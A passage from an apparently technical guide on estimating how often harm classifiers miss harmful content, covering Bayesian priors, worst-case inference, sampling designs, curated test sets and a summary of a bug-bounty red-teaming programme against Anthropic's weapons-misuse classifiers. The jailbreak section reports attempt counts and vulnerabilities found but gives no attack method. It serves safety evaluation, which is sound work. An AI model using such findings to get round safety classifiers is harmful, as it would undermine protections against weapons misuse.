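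Choosing the second prior and giving it a 20% share are also judgements. Cytel's *FDA’s Bayesian Guidance*, a consultancy's commentary on the 2026 draft, says that all methods that adjust the discount to the data are more robust but add parameters and assumptions that someone has to justify. Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, a law firm's summary, adds that companies must show that their use of earlier data won't bias the results.

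### Learning the prior from related data

Dalton set a prior from data that would otherwise go unused. A cancer study may measure thousands of genes, while the classifier uses only a few. Dalton used the discarded genes to estimate how much averages and variances typically differ between genes, and chose the prior for the selected genes to match. For instance, if the averages of the discarded genes are close together, the prior for each selected gene's average is narrow.

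In simulations with 60 labelled items and a true error of about 25%, this calibrated prior gave an RMS 64% lower than five-fold cross-validation when the classifier used one feature, and about 30% lower when it used three to seven. A flat prior did better at low error rates. It differs from the uniform priors that perform poorly near zero because it is flat over the means and variances of bell curves. It therefore favours classes that are far apart, which amounts to assuming a low error rate. In the breast cancer data, the calibrated prior helped most with few genes, and the flat prior often did better with five.

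An operator could apply the same idea to counts. Suppose it has audited a classifier on 20 kinds of harm and now wants a prior for a new kind. If the FNRs have mean μ and variance v across the 20 kinds, the matching beta prior has weight

A = μ(1 − μ)/v − 1.

With a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of six percentage points, A is 24, which gives Beta(2.4, 21.6). Before calculating A, the auditor should subtract the variance due to small samples, or v will be too large and the prior too weak. The prior will still be too favourable if the 20 kinds are the ones the operator understands best, which is likely if the operator dealt with those first.

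*Robust Importance Sampling for Error Estimation* uses data from a related task in the BEE itself. It assumes that each class has a bell-shaped distribution in both the source task, which has many labels, and the target task, which has few. A joint prior links the two tasks, and a relatedness coefficient between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the link. The source data narrow the target's posterior only through this link, so the method never counts a source item as a target item.

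In simulations, closely related source data greatly reduced the error of the estimates. At a relatedness of 0.95, the estimates were about as accurate with five target items per class as with 50. Source data helped less as the amount of target data grew. Large amounts of weakly related source data did little harm, as long as the estimator treated them as source data. The researchers also swapped the averages of the two source classes and fed the data in as if they came from the target. Each added batch of source data then made the estimates worse, and weakly related data did the most damage. This is a good reason not to pool last year's labels with this year's as if they were the same data.

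The link covers only how widely the items in each class spread and how their features vary together. It doesn't cover where the classes are centred, which is why swapping the averages made no difference when the estimator treated the data correctly. This limit is important for an FNR audit because, if harmful posts have drifted towards the threshold since last year, the auditor can learn this only from the new labels.

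The relatedness coefficient is also hard to set. In a test on schizophrenia, the target data came from 555 brain samples, and the researchers used only five per class to train the classifier. Adding source data from another part of the brain made the error estimates considerably more accurate, and a relatedness of 0.99 gave the best results. But the researchers found this value by trying several and comparing the estimates with the true error, which they knew from the remaining 545 samples. An auditor with ten harmful items could not make that comparison and would have to guess the value.

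### What to fix before labelling starts

The FDA expects a company to agree with the agency on the prior and the model before a trial begins, and warns that later changes may undermine the results. It also advises against switching between Bayesian and conventional analysis once a trial has started. In a safety audit, the operator likewise should not choose the prior alone. It also makes sense to fix the prior, the model and the type of analysis before the audit starts, because a few misses can make a different prior seem attractive.

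Before anyone labels an item, the auditor should write down and date:

- the classifier version, its threshold, the policy that defines harm, and the traffic that the audit covers;
- the prior's parameters, and its weight as a number of harmful items;
- every source considered, including those left out and why, with the discount applied to each;
- the number to report and the rule for passing, such as 95% probability that the FNR is below 5%;
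- the probability of passing according to the prior alone, and how often a bad classifier would pass;
- any alternative or worst-case priors that will serve as a check;
- the result that would count as a conflict with the prior, and what happens then.

Under a Beta(1, 49) prior, the probability of two or more misses in ten harmful items is only 2.6%. The auditor could therefore decide in advance to abandon that prior if there are two or more misses, and report the estimate from a uniform prior instead.

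## Testing the result against other priors

Fixing the prior before an audit stops the auditor from choosing one that suits the data, but the conclusion may still depend mostly on the prior. The auditor can check this by changing the prior and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

### Recomputing with other priors

Suppose an audit finds one miss in 50 harmful items, and the operator will release the classifier if there is at least a 95% probability that its FNR is below 5%.

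| Prior | Prior mean | Probability before the audit | Probability after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 5% | 73% |
| Beta(2, 18) | 10% | 25% | 68% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 37% | 80% |
| Beta(1, 49) | 2% | 92% | 96% |

The classifier passes only under the Beta(1, 49) prior, and even with that prior the audit raised the probability by just four percentage points. Anyone who doubts the prior therefore has little reason to accept the pass.

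A large rise in probability can also mislead. As with the robust mixture, much of the rise from 5% to 73% under the uniform prior comes from ruling out very poor classifiers. Comparing two specific rates helps because it needs no prior. One miss in 50 is 5.5 times as probable at an FNR of 2% as at 8%, which is useful evidence but far from decisive.

*Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) proposes a more systematic check. It raises the prior to a power, which strengthens or weakens it, and measures how far the posterior moves. It then does the same to the likelihood, the probability of the data at each possible rate. With a Beta(1, 49) prior and no misses in ten, the probability of an FNR below 5% is 95%. Squaring the prior raises this to 99.6%, and taking its square root lowers it to 83%. The same changes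 to the likelihood give 97% and 94%, so the prior affects the result much more than the data does here. The check cannot detect the influence of a uniform prior, because a uniform prior stays uniform at any power.

### Would the data be surprising?

A prior also predicts what an audit will find. With a imaginary misses and a prior weight of A, the probability of k misses in m harmful items is

C(m, k) × B(a + k, A − a + m − k) / B(a, A − a),

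where B is the beta function, available in any statistical software. Under Beta(1, 49), the probability of five or more misses in 50 is 3%. An auditor who finds five should therefore suspect the prior, even though the robust mixture described earlier would still give it a 76% probability. The same check exposes the prior hidden in 16 score bins. Under Beta(8, 8), a classifier would catch all 20 harmful items in only about one audit in 3,700.

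The statistician Michael Evans calls this situation prior-data conflict. In *Review (MR3407720) for Mathematical Reviews*, he recommends checking the model before the prior. In an audit, that means first checking whether the five misses are copies of one post. Evans adds that conclusions tend to depend heavily on the prior when there is such a conflict.

*On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Sprungk, 2019) supports this. It measures the distance between two distributions by the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If two priors are a distance d apart, their posteriors are at most 2d/Z apart, where Z is the average likelihood under one of the priors, scaled so that the highest likelihood is 1. For Beta(1, 49) and no misses in ten, Z is 0.83, so the posteriors are at most 2.4 times as far apart as the priors. For ten misses in 50, Z is 0.0026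 and the factor is about 770, which is too large to be useful unless the priors are nearly identical, since no two distributions can be more than 1 apart.

The R package *bayprior* (2026) can automate these checks. It calculates conflict and sensitivity measures directly for simple priors such as the beta.

However, small audits often fail to reveal a bad prior. If the true FNR is 10%, an audit of ten harmful items has only a 26% chance of finding the two or more misses that would conflict with Beta(1, 49). No audit can conflict with a uniform prior, because that prior makes every number of misses equally likely.

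### Allowing the prior to be partly wrong

Trying four priors leaves open what a fifth would have shown. An auditor can cover a whole class of priors at once by keeping the chosen prior for a share 1 − ε of the probability and letting the remaining ε be anything. Sprungk quotes an exact formula for the results. The lowest posterior probability of the claim is

P / (1 + ε × h / ((1 − ε) × Z)),

where P is the posterior probability under the original prior, Z is again the average likelihood, and h is the highest likelihood at any FNR that would make the claim false.

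For a Beta(1, 49) prior and no misses in ten harmful items, P is 95.2%, Z is 0.83 and h is 0.95^10, or 0.60. With ε = 10%, the probability of an FNR below 5% could be from 88% to 96%. Raising the bottom of that range to 95% would take 32 harmful items without a miss.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

An auditor may not trust even 90% of a full prior. They may believe only that a classifier probably misses no more than 1% of harmful items, whereas a beta distribution assigns a probability to every possible range of miss rates. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that completing the prior in this way "adds extra, unjustified assumptions", which are dangerous when failures are rare. In their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor specifies only the beliefs they can justify, then finds the prior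 consistent with those beliefs that gives the least favourable conclusion. Researchers developed CBI for software such as nuclear protection systems, and Zhao and colleagues apply it to self-driving cars.

When an audit finds no misses, the worst prior is easy to find. Suppose the auditor believes with probability q that the FNR is at most t, and wants to claim that it is at most b, where b > t. If the FNR is x, the probability of no misses in m harmful items is (1 − x)^m, which falls as x rises.

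- The probability q has to lie somewhere between 0 and t. It supports the claim least at t itself, where a clean audit is least likely.
- The remaining 1 − q can lie anywhere above t. It does the most damage just above b, where the claim is false but a clean audit is as likely as it can be for a false claim.

Bayes' rule then gives the worst-case probability that the FNR is at most b:

q(1 − t)^m / [q(1 − t)^m + (1 − q)(1 − b)^m].

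Written as odds, this is q / (1 − q) multiplied by ((1 − t) / (1 − b))^m. With t = 1% and b = 5%, each harmful item the classifier catches multiplies the odds by 0.99 / 0.95, or 1.042. An auditor who starts with q = 0.5, or even odds, needs 72 such items to reach 95%, or odds of 19 to 1.

Beta(1, 49) gives a 39% probability to an FNR of 1% or less. If the auditor keeps only that belief, the worst prior consistent with it needs 83 items to reach 95% probability that the FNR is below 5%, whereas the full Beta prior needed ten. The rest of the curve's shape, which the auditor may have chosen for convenience, therefore accounts for the difference of 73 labelled harmful items. The uniform prior needs 58, fewer than the worst prior, because it puts most of its probability on FNRs far above 5%, which a few items can rule out, while the worst prior places all its bad classifiers just above 5%.

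The number of items also depends on how far t is below b. For q = 0.5 and b = 5%:

| Believed bound t | Harmful items needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 58 |
| 1% | 72 |
| 2% | 95 |
| 3% | 142 |
| 4% | 282 |
| 5% | No number is enough |

When t equals b, the two powers in the formula cancel and the worst-case probability is always q. The worst prior then allows only two FNRs, one exactly at the limit and one barely above it, and no audit can tell them apart. If an auditor knows only that Beta(1, 49) puts 92% probability on an FNR below 5%, the worst-case probability is still 92% after a million clean items. If t is larger than b, the worst-case probability is zero, since the FNR could lie between b and t.

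If the auditor adds a second belief, accepting what Beta(1, 49) implies at both 1% and 5%, the number of items needed falls from 83 to 24. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show that the worst-case answer converges to the ordinary Bayesian one as the assessor specifies a beta prior in increasing detail. Their result is for a related quantity, the probability that software will handle its next tasks without failing.

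They also stress that such a result is conservative only for the question asked. In the audit with q = 0.5 and 72 clean items, the prior that is worst for the claim "at most 5%" gives a posterior mean FNR of 1.2%. Another prior consistent with the same belief, which places the doubtful half of its probability at an FNR of about 2.7%, gives 1.4%. An auditor who wants both a cautious estimate and a cautious bound has to find the worst-case prior for each separately.

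CBI also assumes that q is correct, so it protects against errors in the parts of the prior that were left unspecified but not against an overconfident q. An operator who claims q = 0.9 needs only 19 clean items to reach 95%, and a classifier that misses 10% of harmful items would pass that test 14% of the time.

### What a miss does to the worst case

Earlier versions of CBI handled only tests without failures. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) extended it to tests with rare failures. The extension needs one more belief, a lower limit on the failure rate. Without that limit, the worst prior can put all of q on an FNR of exactly zero. A single miss then rules out that value and permanently reduces the worst-case probability to zero.

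Suppose the auditor with q = 0.5 also believes that no classifier of this kind has an FNR below 0.1%. After 72 clean items, the worst-case probability is 95%. If the classifier misses the next item, that probability drops to 43%, and it takes another 65 clean items to return to 95%. The auditor should choose the lower limit on the FNR before the audit, because with a higher limit, fewer clean items are needed to return to 95% after a miss.

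### When the record omits the type of failure

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, a 2026 study also by Salako and Muhammad, applies CBI to classifiers that make two kinds of mistake. Each classification is a false positive with probability P, a false negative with probability Q, or correct. The assessor wants to claim that the overall failure rate, P + Q, is at most b.

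Four theorems give the worst-case confidence in that claim. They cover records with and without failure types, and assessors who set a lower limit on P + Q only or on P and Q separately. All four share the structure of the formula for the FNR. In each, one point represents a reliable classifier that makes the observed record as unlikely as possible, and the other represents an unreliable classifier that makes the record as likely as possible.

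In the worked example, an assessor is 90% confident that a driving monitor fails in at most 1.09 of every 10 billion classifications. The assessor also believes that neither type of failure has a probability below 10⁻¹⁵. As long as the monitor makes no mistakes, all four theorems require the same number of classifications for 95% confidence. The monitor then makes one mistake after about 900 billion correct classifications. If the record omits the type of mistake, about ten billion more correct classifications restore the assessor's confidence. If the record includes the type, the assessor needs about ten trillion, and no number is enough if the assessor has a lower limit only on P + Q instead of on each probability.

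Counterintuitively, knowing which kind of mistake occurred makes the requirement harsher, because the worst prior can then describe a monitor that almost never makes that kind of mistake but makes the other kind as often as the target allows. Such a monitor would have been very unlikely to produce this record, so the mistake counts heavily against the hypothesis that the monitor is reliable. When the record shows only "one failure", the calculation doesn't distinguish the two kinds, and this possibility drops out.

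An assessor who used the coarse record with the worst possible prior could therefore still be far too optimistic. CBI gives the worst result over priors only for a given record and model, and a more detailed record can give a worse one. To address this, Salako and Muhammad calculate the worst case for every possible combination of failure types and report the lowest. Two failures of unknown type require three calculations. The same problem could arise in a safety audit that counts misses without recording whether they were threats, scams or something else.

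The study's figures do not apply to the FNR, because Q is the probability that any given item, harmful or not, is a false negative. Q equals prevalence times the FNR, so it can be tiny when harmful items are rare, even if the FNR is high. To make a claim about the FNR, an auditor should use the earlier formula and count only harmful items.

Salako and Muhammad also examine doubts about whether the classifications are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) had already dropped the independence assumption for software tests. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, worst-case confidence rises at first as clean results accumulate, then falls towards zero. This is because an unreliable classifier can have a long clean run if the cases happen to be easy, as they might be when an auditor labels consecutive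 posts from one quiet afternoon.

### Is Bayesian inference brittle?

CBI varies the prior on a single rate. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, also treated the distribution of the data as uncertain. They found that two analysts with almost identical models can reach opposite conclusions from the same data, however much there is.

They begin with a case where this doesn't happen. A bag holds 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. If a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the one that always lands heads is 91%. Small errors in the number of coins or in their fairness barely change this. The problem arises when the data can take any value on a continuous scale. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013), by the same researchers, considers estimating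 the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1. An analyst may specify a prior for the distribution's mean, its variance and any finite number of similar features. Even then, if the measurements are precise enough, the posterior estimate can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the features left unspecified.

To see how the proof works, suppose the only observation is 0.5. The analyst makes values extremely close to 0.5 almost impossible under every candidate distribution except those with an average near 1. The affected range is so narrow that each distribution hardly changes, but now only the distributions with an average near 1 can explain the observation, so the estimate jumps from 0.5 to almost 1.

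In *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, Wallstrom and Higdon (2013) accept the mathematics but reject the conclusion, because nobody could place the notches before seeing the data or would believe in them afterwards. In their example, four observations between 0.15 and 0.40 give an estimate of 0.26. Notches can push the estimate close to 1 by leaving only distributions that give such low values a probability of about 10⁻³⁸. Evans also objects that the class of priors is too large to be informative and that real measurements have finite precision.

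Owhadi and colleagues reply that worst-case priors always depend on the data, so accepting this objection would mean dismissing sensitivity analysis altogether. They also tried limiting how far the candidate distributions could disagree about the probability of the data. In one example, the posterior probability of an event could reach 80% when they allowed a factor of two either side of a reference value, and 99% when they allowed a factor of ten, however many observations there were. When they allowed no disagreement, the answer was stable but the analyst learned nothing from the data. In *Wasserman on Wasserman* (2013), the statistician Larry Wasserman listed the challenge among those that "remain unanswered".

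For an FNR estimated from counts, the dispute matters little. A harmful item is either flagged or allowed, and the probability of k misses depends only on the FNR, which leaves no room for a notch. Owhadi and colleagues describe Bayesian methods as robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite. The objection about data-dependent priors doesn't affect the zero-miss formula either, because its worst prior puts all its probability on t and b, which the auditor can write down before labelling anything. The result is still sensitive to the prior in the ordinary way. Even without notches, an auditor who allowed every conceivable prior on the FNR would get a range from 0% to 100%.

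Estimates based on classifier scores are more sensitive to modelling assumptions, since scores are continuous. In an extreme example of the tail problem described earlier, Owhadi and colleagues show that two distributions with the same mean and standard deviation can differ by a factor of 14 million in the probability of a value at least six standard deviations from the mean. An auditor who fits a curve to scores therefore has to test other curves as well as other priors.

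## Drawing the items to be labelled

The FNR formulas so far assume that the labelled harmful items are drawn at random from all the harmful items the classifier receives. An auditor with few labels has good reason to look where harmful items are easier to find, but the classifier may miss those items at a different rate from harmful items overall.

### Random items from traffic

Bluesky is a social network that publishes its posts and moderation labels, so outsiders can audit it without the company's help. Singh and colleagues collected the labels that its default moderation service had put on 10.6 million posts in 2025. They drew two samples of 1,000 posts, one from the posts with a harm label and one from all posts. Two of the researchers judged each post against Bluesky's policies, and a third settled disagreements.

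The random sample contained 27 harmful posts, of which the service had flagged six. Its recall was therefore 0.222, as published, and its FNR was 21/27, or 78%. The exact 95% interval for the FNR is 58% to 91%. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian estimate is 22/29, or 76%, with a standard deviation of eight percentage points. A thousand labels were enough to show that the service misses most harmful posts, but the share it misses could plausibly be anywhere from about three-fifths to nine-tenths.

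The 78% also combines two different processes. Bluesky labels sexual and graphic images automatically, usually within seconds, but relies mainly on people to label rude, intolerant or threatening posts. Of the 27 harmful posts, ten were of the kinds it labels automatically, and it missed four of them (40%, with an interval from 12% to 74%). It missed all 17 posts of the other kinds, which puts the FNR for those posts above 84% with 95% confidence. The median delay for the "rude" label was 8.4 days, so an auditor who checks too early will count as misses some posts that moderators would later label.

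The published precision of 0.837 is the share of sampled labelled posts that the researchers agreed were harmful. They had sampled about 111 posts for each of nine harm labels, but on Bluesky itself "porn" accounts for 71% of those labels. All the sampled posts labelled "porn" were harmful, compared with only 51% of those labelled "rude". Weighting each label's precision by how often the service applies it gives an overall precision of about 95%. The same correction works for any sample drawn at uneven rates, as long as the auditor knows those rates.

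### Sampling flagged and allowed items separately

An operator's logs show exactly what share of items the classifier flags. The auditor can use this by sampling the flagged and allowed items separately. Let f be the flagged share, p the precision and e the share of allowed items that are harmful. Out of all items, a share f × p is harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − f) × e is harmful and allowed. The FNR is the second share divided by the sum of both:

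FNR = (1 − f)e / [(1 − f)e + f × p].

In the random sample from Bluesky, the number of caught posts also depended on chance. With a flag rate of exactly 0.6% known from logs and a precision of 95%, the same 21 misses among 994 allowed posts would have given an interval of about 70% to 85%, instead of 58% to 91%.

The method is much less impressive when the auditor finds no misses. Suppose a classifier flags 0.5% of items with a precision of 80%, so caught items make up 0.4% of traffic. The auditor labels 1,000 allowed items and finds nothing harmful. The exact 95% upper limit for e is then 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or 0.30%, and the FNR could be as high as

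0.298% / (0.298% + 0.4%) = 43%.

This is less surprising when we count harmful items. A random sample with 1,000 allowed items would also include about five flagged ones, four of them harmful. Finding that all 1,000 allowed items are harmless therefore provides only slightly more evidence about the classifier than seeing it catch four harmful items in a row.

Labelling more flagged items would barely help to estimate the false negative rate (FNR). If 80 out of 100 flagged items are harmful, the precision could be from 71% to 87%, but varying it across that range only moves the upper limit for the FNR between 41% and 46%.

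A Bayesian estimate for the same audit depends on where the auditor puts the prior:

| Prior | Estimated FNR | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on e | 17% | 43% |
| Jeffreys on e | 9% | 32% |
| Uniform on the FNR | 14% | 36% |
| Beta(2, 8) on the FNR | 13% | 29% |

The uniform prior on e produces an estimate of 17% even when the labelled sample contains no misses. With f and p as above, it puts 99.6% probability on an FNR above 50% before anyone has labelled an allowed item. Like the 16 score bins, it therefore contains a hidden strong prior on the FNR.

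An auditor who knows something about the FNR should put the prior there and work out e for each possible FNR:

e = f × p × FNR / [(1 − f)(1 − FNR)].

The posterior is no longer a beta distribution, but a computer can apply Bayes' rule over a fine grid of FNRs. With the Beta(2, 8) prior, the 1,000 clean labels lower the estimate from 20% to 13%. Catching ten out of ten harmful items lowered it from 20% to 10%.

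Lawyers have the same problem when they search millions of documents for evidence and have to show that they missed little. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studied how to estimate recall from separate samples of the retrieved and unretrieved documents. The obvious method, putting the two sample proportions straight into the recall formula, tends to overstate recall. In one of Webber's examples, a search retrieves 1,000 relevant documents and leaves 3,000 among 100,000 unretrieved ones. True recall is 25%, but with 100 labels from each group, the average estimate is 31%. In about one audit in 20, the unretrieved sample contains no relevant documents, so the estimate is 100%. This happens more often with smaller samples, which Webber calls a perverse incentive for people who evaluate their own work.

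Webber prefers a Bayesian method that draws a possible number of relevant documents for each group from that group's posterior, calculates recall, and repeats this 40,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, and in a classifier audit the average of the corresponding FNRs is the BEE. In simulations of legal searches, where relevant documents were rare, these intervals contained the true recall about 95% of the time, compared with 86% for the usual normal approximation. Webber recommends a prior equivalent to adding half a relevant document and half an irrelevant one to each group's sample, because a uniform prior tended to understate recall when relevant documents were scarce. Drawing one-fifth of the labelled sample from retrieved documents and four-fifths from the rest gave close to the narrowest intervals in a range of cases.

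### Oversampling by score

Most of the difficulty comes from the huge number of harmless items among those the classifier allowed. An auditor can try to avoid them by labelling more of the items that a model scores as suspicious. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. A post's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score, and even the lowest-scoring posts have some chance. Across three policy areas, using the score raised the share of violating posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

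The plain BEE formulas fail with such a sample because they assume that every harmful item was equally likely to be in it. On the platform with 100,000 posts, the classifier catches 500 harmful posts and misses 500. Suppose that 350 of the misses are among 4,375 allowed posts with scores just below the threshold, and the other 150 are among the remaining 95,000. An auditor who labels 500 posts from each group will find about 40 misses in the first and perhaps one in the second. If the auditor also labels 100 flagged posts, 80 of them harmful, the plain formula with a uniform prior gives an FNR of 42/123, or 34%. With 500 flagged posts, 400 of them harmful, it gives 42/443, or 9%. The true FNR is 50%, and the two estimates differ only because the auditor labelled different numbers of flagged posts.

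Selecting posts by score doesn't change how common harm is within a narrow score band, provided that the auditor samples at random inside the band. This suggests a Bayesian replacement for the plain formula. The auditor gives each band j its own harmful share e_j, updates it on the labels from that band, and combines the bands using their true sizes N_j:

FNR = (sum of N_j × e_j over the allowed bands) / (sum of N_j × e_j over all bands).

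As in Webber's method, the estimate is the average FNR over many draws from the posteriors. Here too, the priors must be chosen carefully. Suppose the auditor treats the allowed posts as a single band, labels 1,000 of them and finds no misses. With a uniform prior on e, and taking the 500 caught posts as known, the estimated FNR is about 15%. Splitting the allowed posts into ten equal bands, with a uniform prior and 100 labelled posts in each and still no misses, raises the estimate to about 65%.

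The other replacement uses weights instead of a prior. Each labelled harmful item counts as 1/π items, where π was its probability of selection, and the FNR is the weighted number of misses divided by the weighted number of harmful items. In the example, a near miss counts as 8.75 posts and a low-scoring miss as 190. If the auditor finds 40 near misses and no low-scoring ones, the estimated FNR is 41%, taking the 500 caught posts as known. One low-scoring miss raises it to 52% and two raise it to 59%. The weighted number of misses is right on average, but about 45% of such audits would find no low-scoring miss.

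Finding more misses improves the estimate only modestly. A random sample of 1,000 allowed posts would contain about five misses, and its estimate of the total would have a standard error of 222. The uneven sample finds about 41 misses, but its standard error is still 177 because nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the 95,000 low-scoring posts. The split with the smallest standard error, 157, would put about three-quarters of the labels on those posts.

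Relying too heavily on the score can widen the interval. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues with 10,000 labels, selecting items with probability proportional to the score narrowed the interval by 46%. Squaring the score narrowed it by about another 15%, but some weights became so large that the effective sample size, by a standard measure, was only 8% of the nominal size. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. These results are for prevalence. Estimating an FNR has an added difficulty if the score comes from the classifier under audit, because the classifier's worst misses have the lowest scores and therefore the lowest chance of selection. A score from a different model is safer. Pinterest also weights by views. An FNR calculated that way would be the share of all views of harmful posts that went to posts the classifier allowed,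 and one popular post can dominate it.

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, let the auditor adjust the selection as labels come in. After each batch, a Bayesian model updates its predictions of which items are harmful, and the next batch concentrates on the items that would reduce the uncertainty most. The final estimate still uses the weights, so a poor model makes it less precise, but in a large sample doesn't bias it towards the model's predictions. The method did as well as or better than four alternatives in six of seven tests. It suits an auditor who trusts prior knowledge to guide which items to label but doesn't want it to influence the estimate.

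The gains from such designs vary widely. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divided items into groups and used scores to select items within each group. On a set of handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen this way were as informative as about 900 random ones. On breast cancer data, selection by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but the combined method was 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling. On another set of digits, selection by score alone did better than the combined method. These tests measured the overall error rate, so they don't show how much an auditor would gain when estimating an FNR.

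### Curated test sets and user reports

An auditor can avoid the search by using a collection of known harmful items. This can give a very precise estimate of the FNR, but only for items like those in the collection.

Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for scams, bullying and gambling problems. The test set has 2,332 messages and conversations in English, Ukrainian and mixed varieties such as Surzhyk, a blend of Ukrainian and Russian. Language models wrote them, and 1,179 are harmful. The FNR was 11.4% in English (95% interval 9.3% to 13.9%), 7.4% for messages originally written in Ukrainian, and 2.1% in Surzhyk. Language itself may not be the cause of these differences. When Tuzhykov compared 238 English messages with their Ukrainian translations, the service classified four correctly only in English and seven only in Ukrainian,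 a difference that could easily be chance.

Who was speaking made a much larger difference:

| Harmful messages | Number | Missed | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the perpetrator | 814 | 40 | 4.9% |
| From a victim, about ongoing harm | 258 | 26 | 10.1% |
| From a third party, about ongoing harm | 107 | 39 | 36.4% |
| All | 1,179 | 105 | 8.9% |

The overall FNR of 8.9% holds only for this mix of speakers. If third parties wrote 60% of the harmful messages on a platform, and perpetrators and victims 20% each, the same service would miss about 25% of them. An auditor who knew the real mix could reweight the results, but they would need labels from real traffic to learn it.

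The FNR also varied with the model that wrote the text. The service missed 6.4% of harmful messages from Claude, 10.5% of those from Gemini, and 32% of those from Qwen, which supplied only 28. Tuzhykov concludes that the headline results may be too optimistic for text written by people, which the test set doesn't include. The FNR can also change quickly with the software. After a new release the next day, it fell from 10.0% to 2.7% on cases where the request was identical.

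The vendor, Tuteliq, engaged ImproveIT Solutions to have the test done, and ImproveIT Solutions paid for the study. Tuteliq supplied free access and could correct factual errors in the manuscript, but had no editorial control. Tuzhykov was also the only human reviewer of the labels. These are reasons to be cautious about the low overall FNR, but they don't readily explain why the service did so much worse on reports from third parties.

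A confidence interval for a curated set doesn't account for the difference between that set and real traffic. Adding more curated items narrows the interval without correcting for that difference. The version of the BEE in *Robust Importance Sampling for Error Estimation* doesn't solve this, because it needs a random sample from the second population, and a curated set isn't one.

Artificial examples are still useful for building a classifier. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, developed AI scanners that look for flaws in tests of AI agents. Real transcripts contained few clear flaws, so they created artificial examples to help develop the scanners. They left those examples out when measuring performance, which is sensible practice for safety classifiers too.

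User reports consist of real traffic, but users choose what to report. Dobi and colleagues note that people tend not to report harmful content they were looking for, and found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed reports at Pinterest. Reports can also mislead when used to compare two versions of a classifier. Since confirmed reports are posts the old version missed, its FNR on them is 100% by construction. Any new version that catches some of these posts will look better, even if it misses as many harmful posts overall.

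### Searching for misses

Some auditors look for items the classifier is likely to miss. After measuring recall, Singh and colleagues took 336 posts that Bluesky had labelled automatically and found the most similar unlabelled post for each. Of these 336 lookalikes, 36 were harmful posts the automated system had missed. In 22 cases, an image-recognition score was just below the level needed for a label. In the other 14, the image model had detected suggestive content in a category that Bluesky's published rules didn't use.

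This is valuable to anyone trying to fix the system. However, Singh and colleagues incorrectly describe the result, 10.7% of the lookalikes, as a lower bound on the loss of recall. It is the share of harmful posts in a group selected for its resemblance to known harm, and the calculation leaves out the harmful posts that the system caught.

Red-teaming extends the search by having people attack the system on purpose. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifiers that Anthropic built to stop its language models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A detector that needs little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

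Anthropic offered rewards for a jailbreak that would get the system to answer eight forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions, and it took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

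The 198,000 attempts weren't a random sample of harmful requests, because attackers learn from each failure and change their approach. Many attempts may also have been harmless experiments, and the one vulnerability was a method of attack that someone could use repeatedly. So the BEE of about 0.001% that a uniform prior gives for one miss in 198,000 is meaningless as an FNR. A different prior can't fix this, because Bayes' rule requires the probability of the observed result at each possible FNR, and the FNR on ordinary traffic doesn't determine how long a persistent attacker will need. One classifier might miss 10% of ordinary harmful requests in ways that nobody can predict or exploit, while another might miss almost none until somebody posts a working jailbreak online, and then miss nearly every request that uses it.

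Whether a search finds a jailbreak also depends on who is searching. Participants in the same programme had tested an earlier two-stage version and found no jailbreak that got the model to answer all the questions in nearly as much detail as an unprotected model. Experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for that version, although Cunningham and colleagues note that this took substantial effort and automated tools.

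Even comparisons between systems are uncertain. The attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation of classifiers and one in 198,000 attempts on the new system, so the earlier rate was about 3.7 times as high. But if the new system were just as easy to break, and each attempt had the same small chance of success, attackers would still find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time.

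Random sampling is hardly a practical alternative for a system like this. If the system flags 0.05% of traffic and every flag is correct, an auditor who labels 1,000 allowed queries and finds none harmful still has an upper limit of 86% for the FNR. Red-teaming can at least show what kinds of request get through. The auditor can then look for those kinds in real traffic, sample them as a separate group with a known probability, and include the results in a weighted estimate.

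## Handling mistakes in the human labels

The estimates so far assume that every human label is correct. When harm is rare, even a small rate of reviewer error can make these estimates badly wrong.

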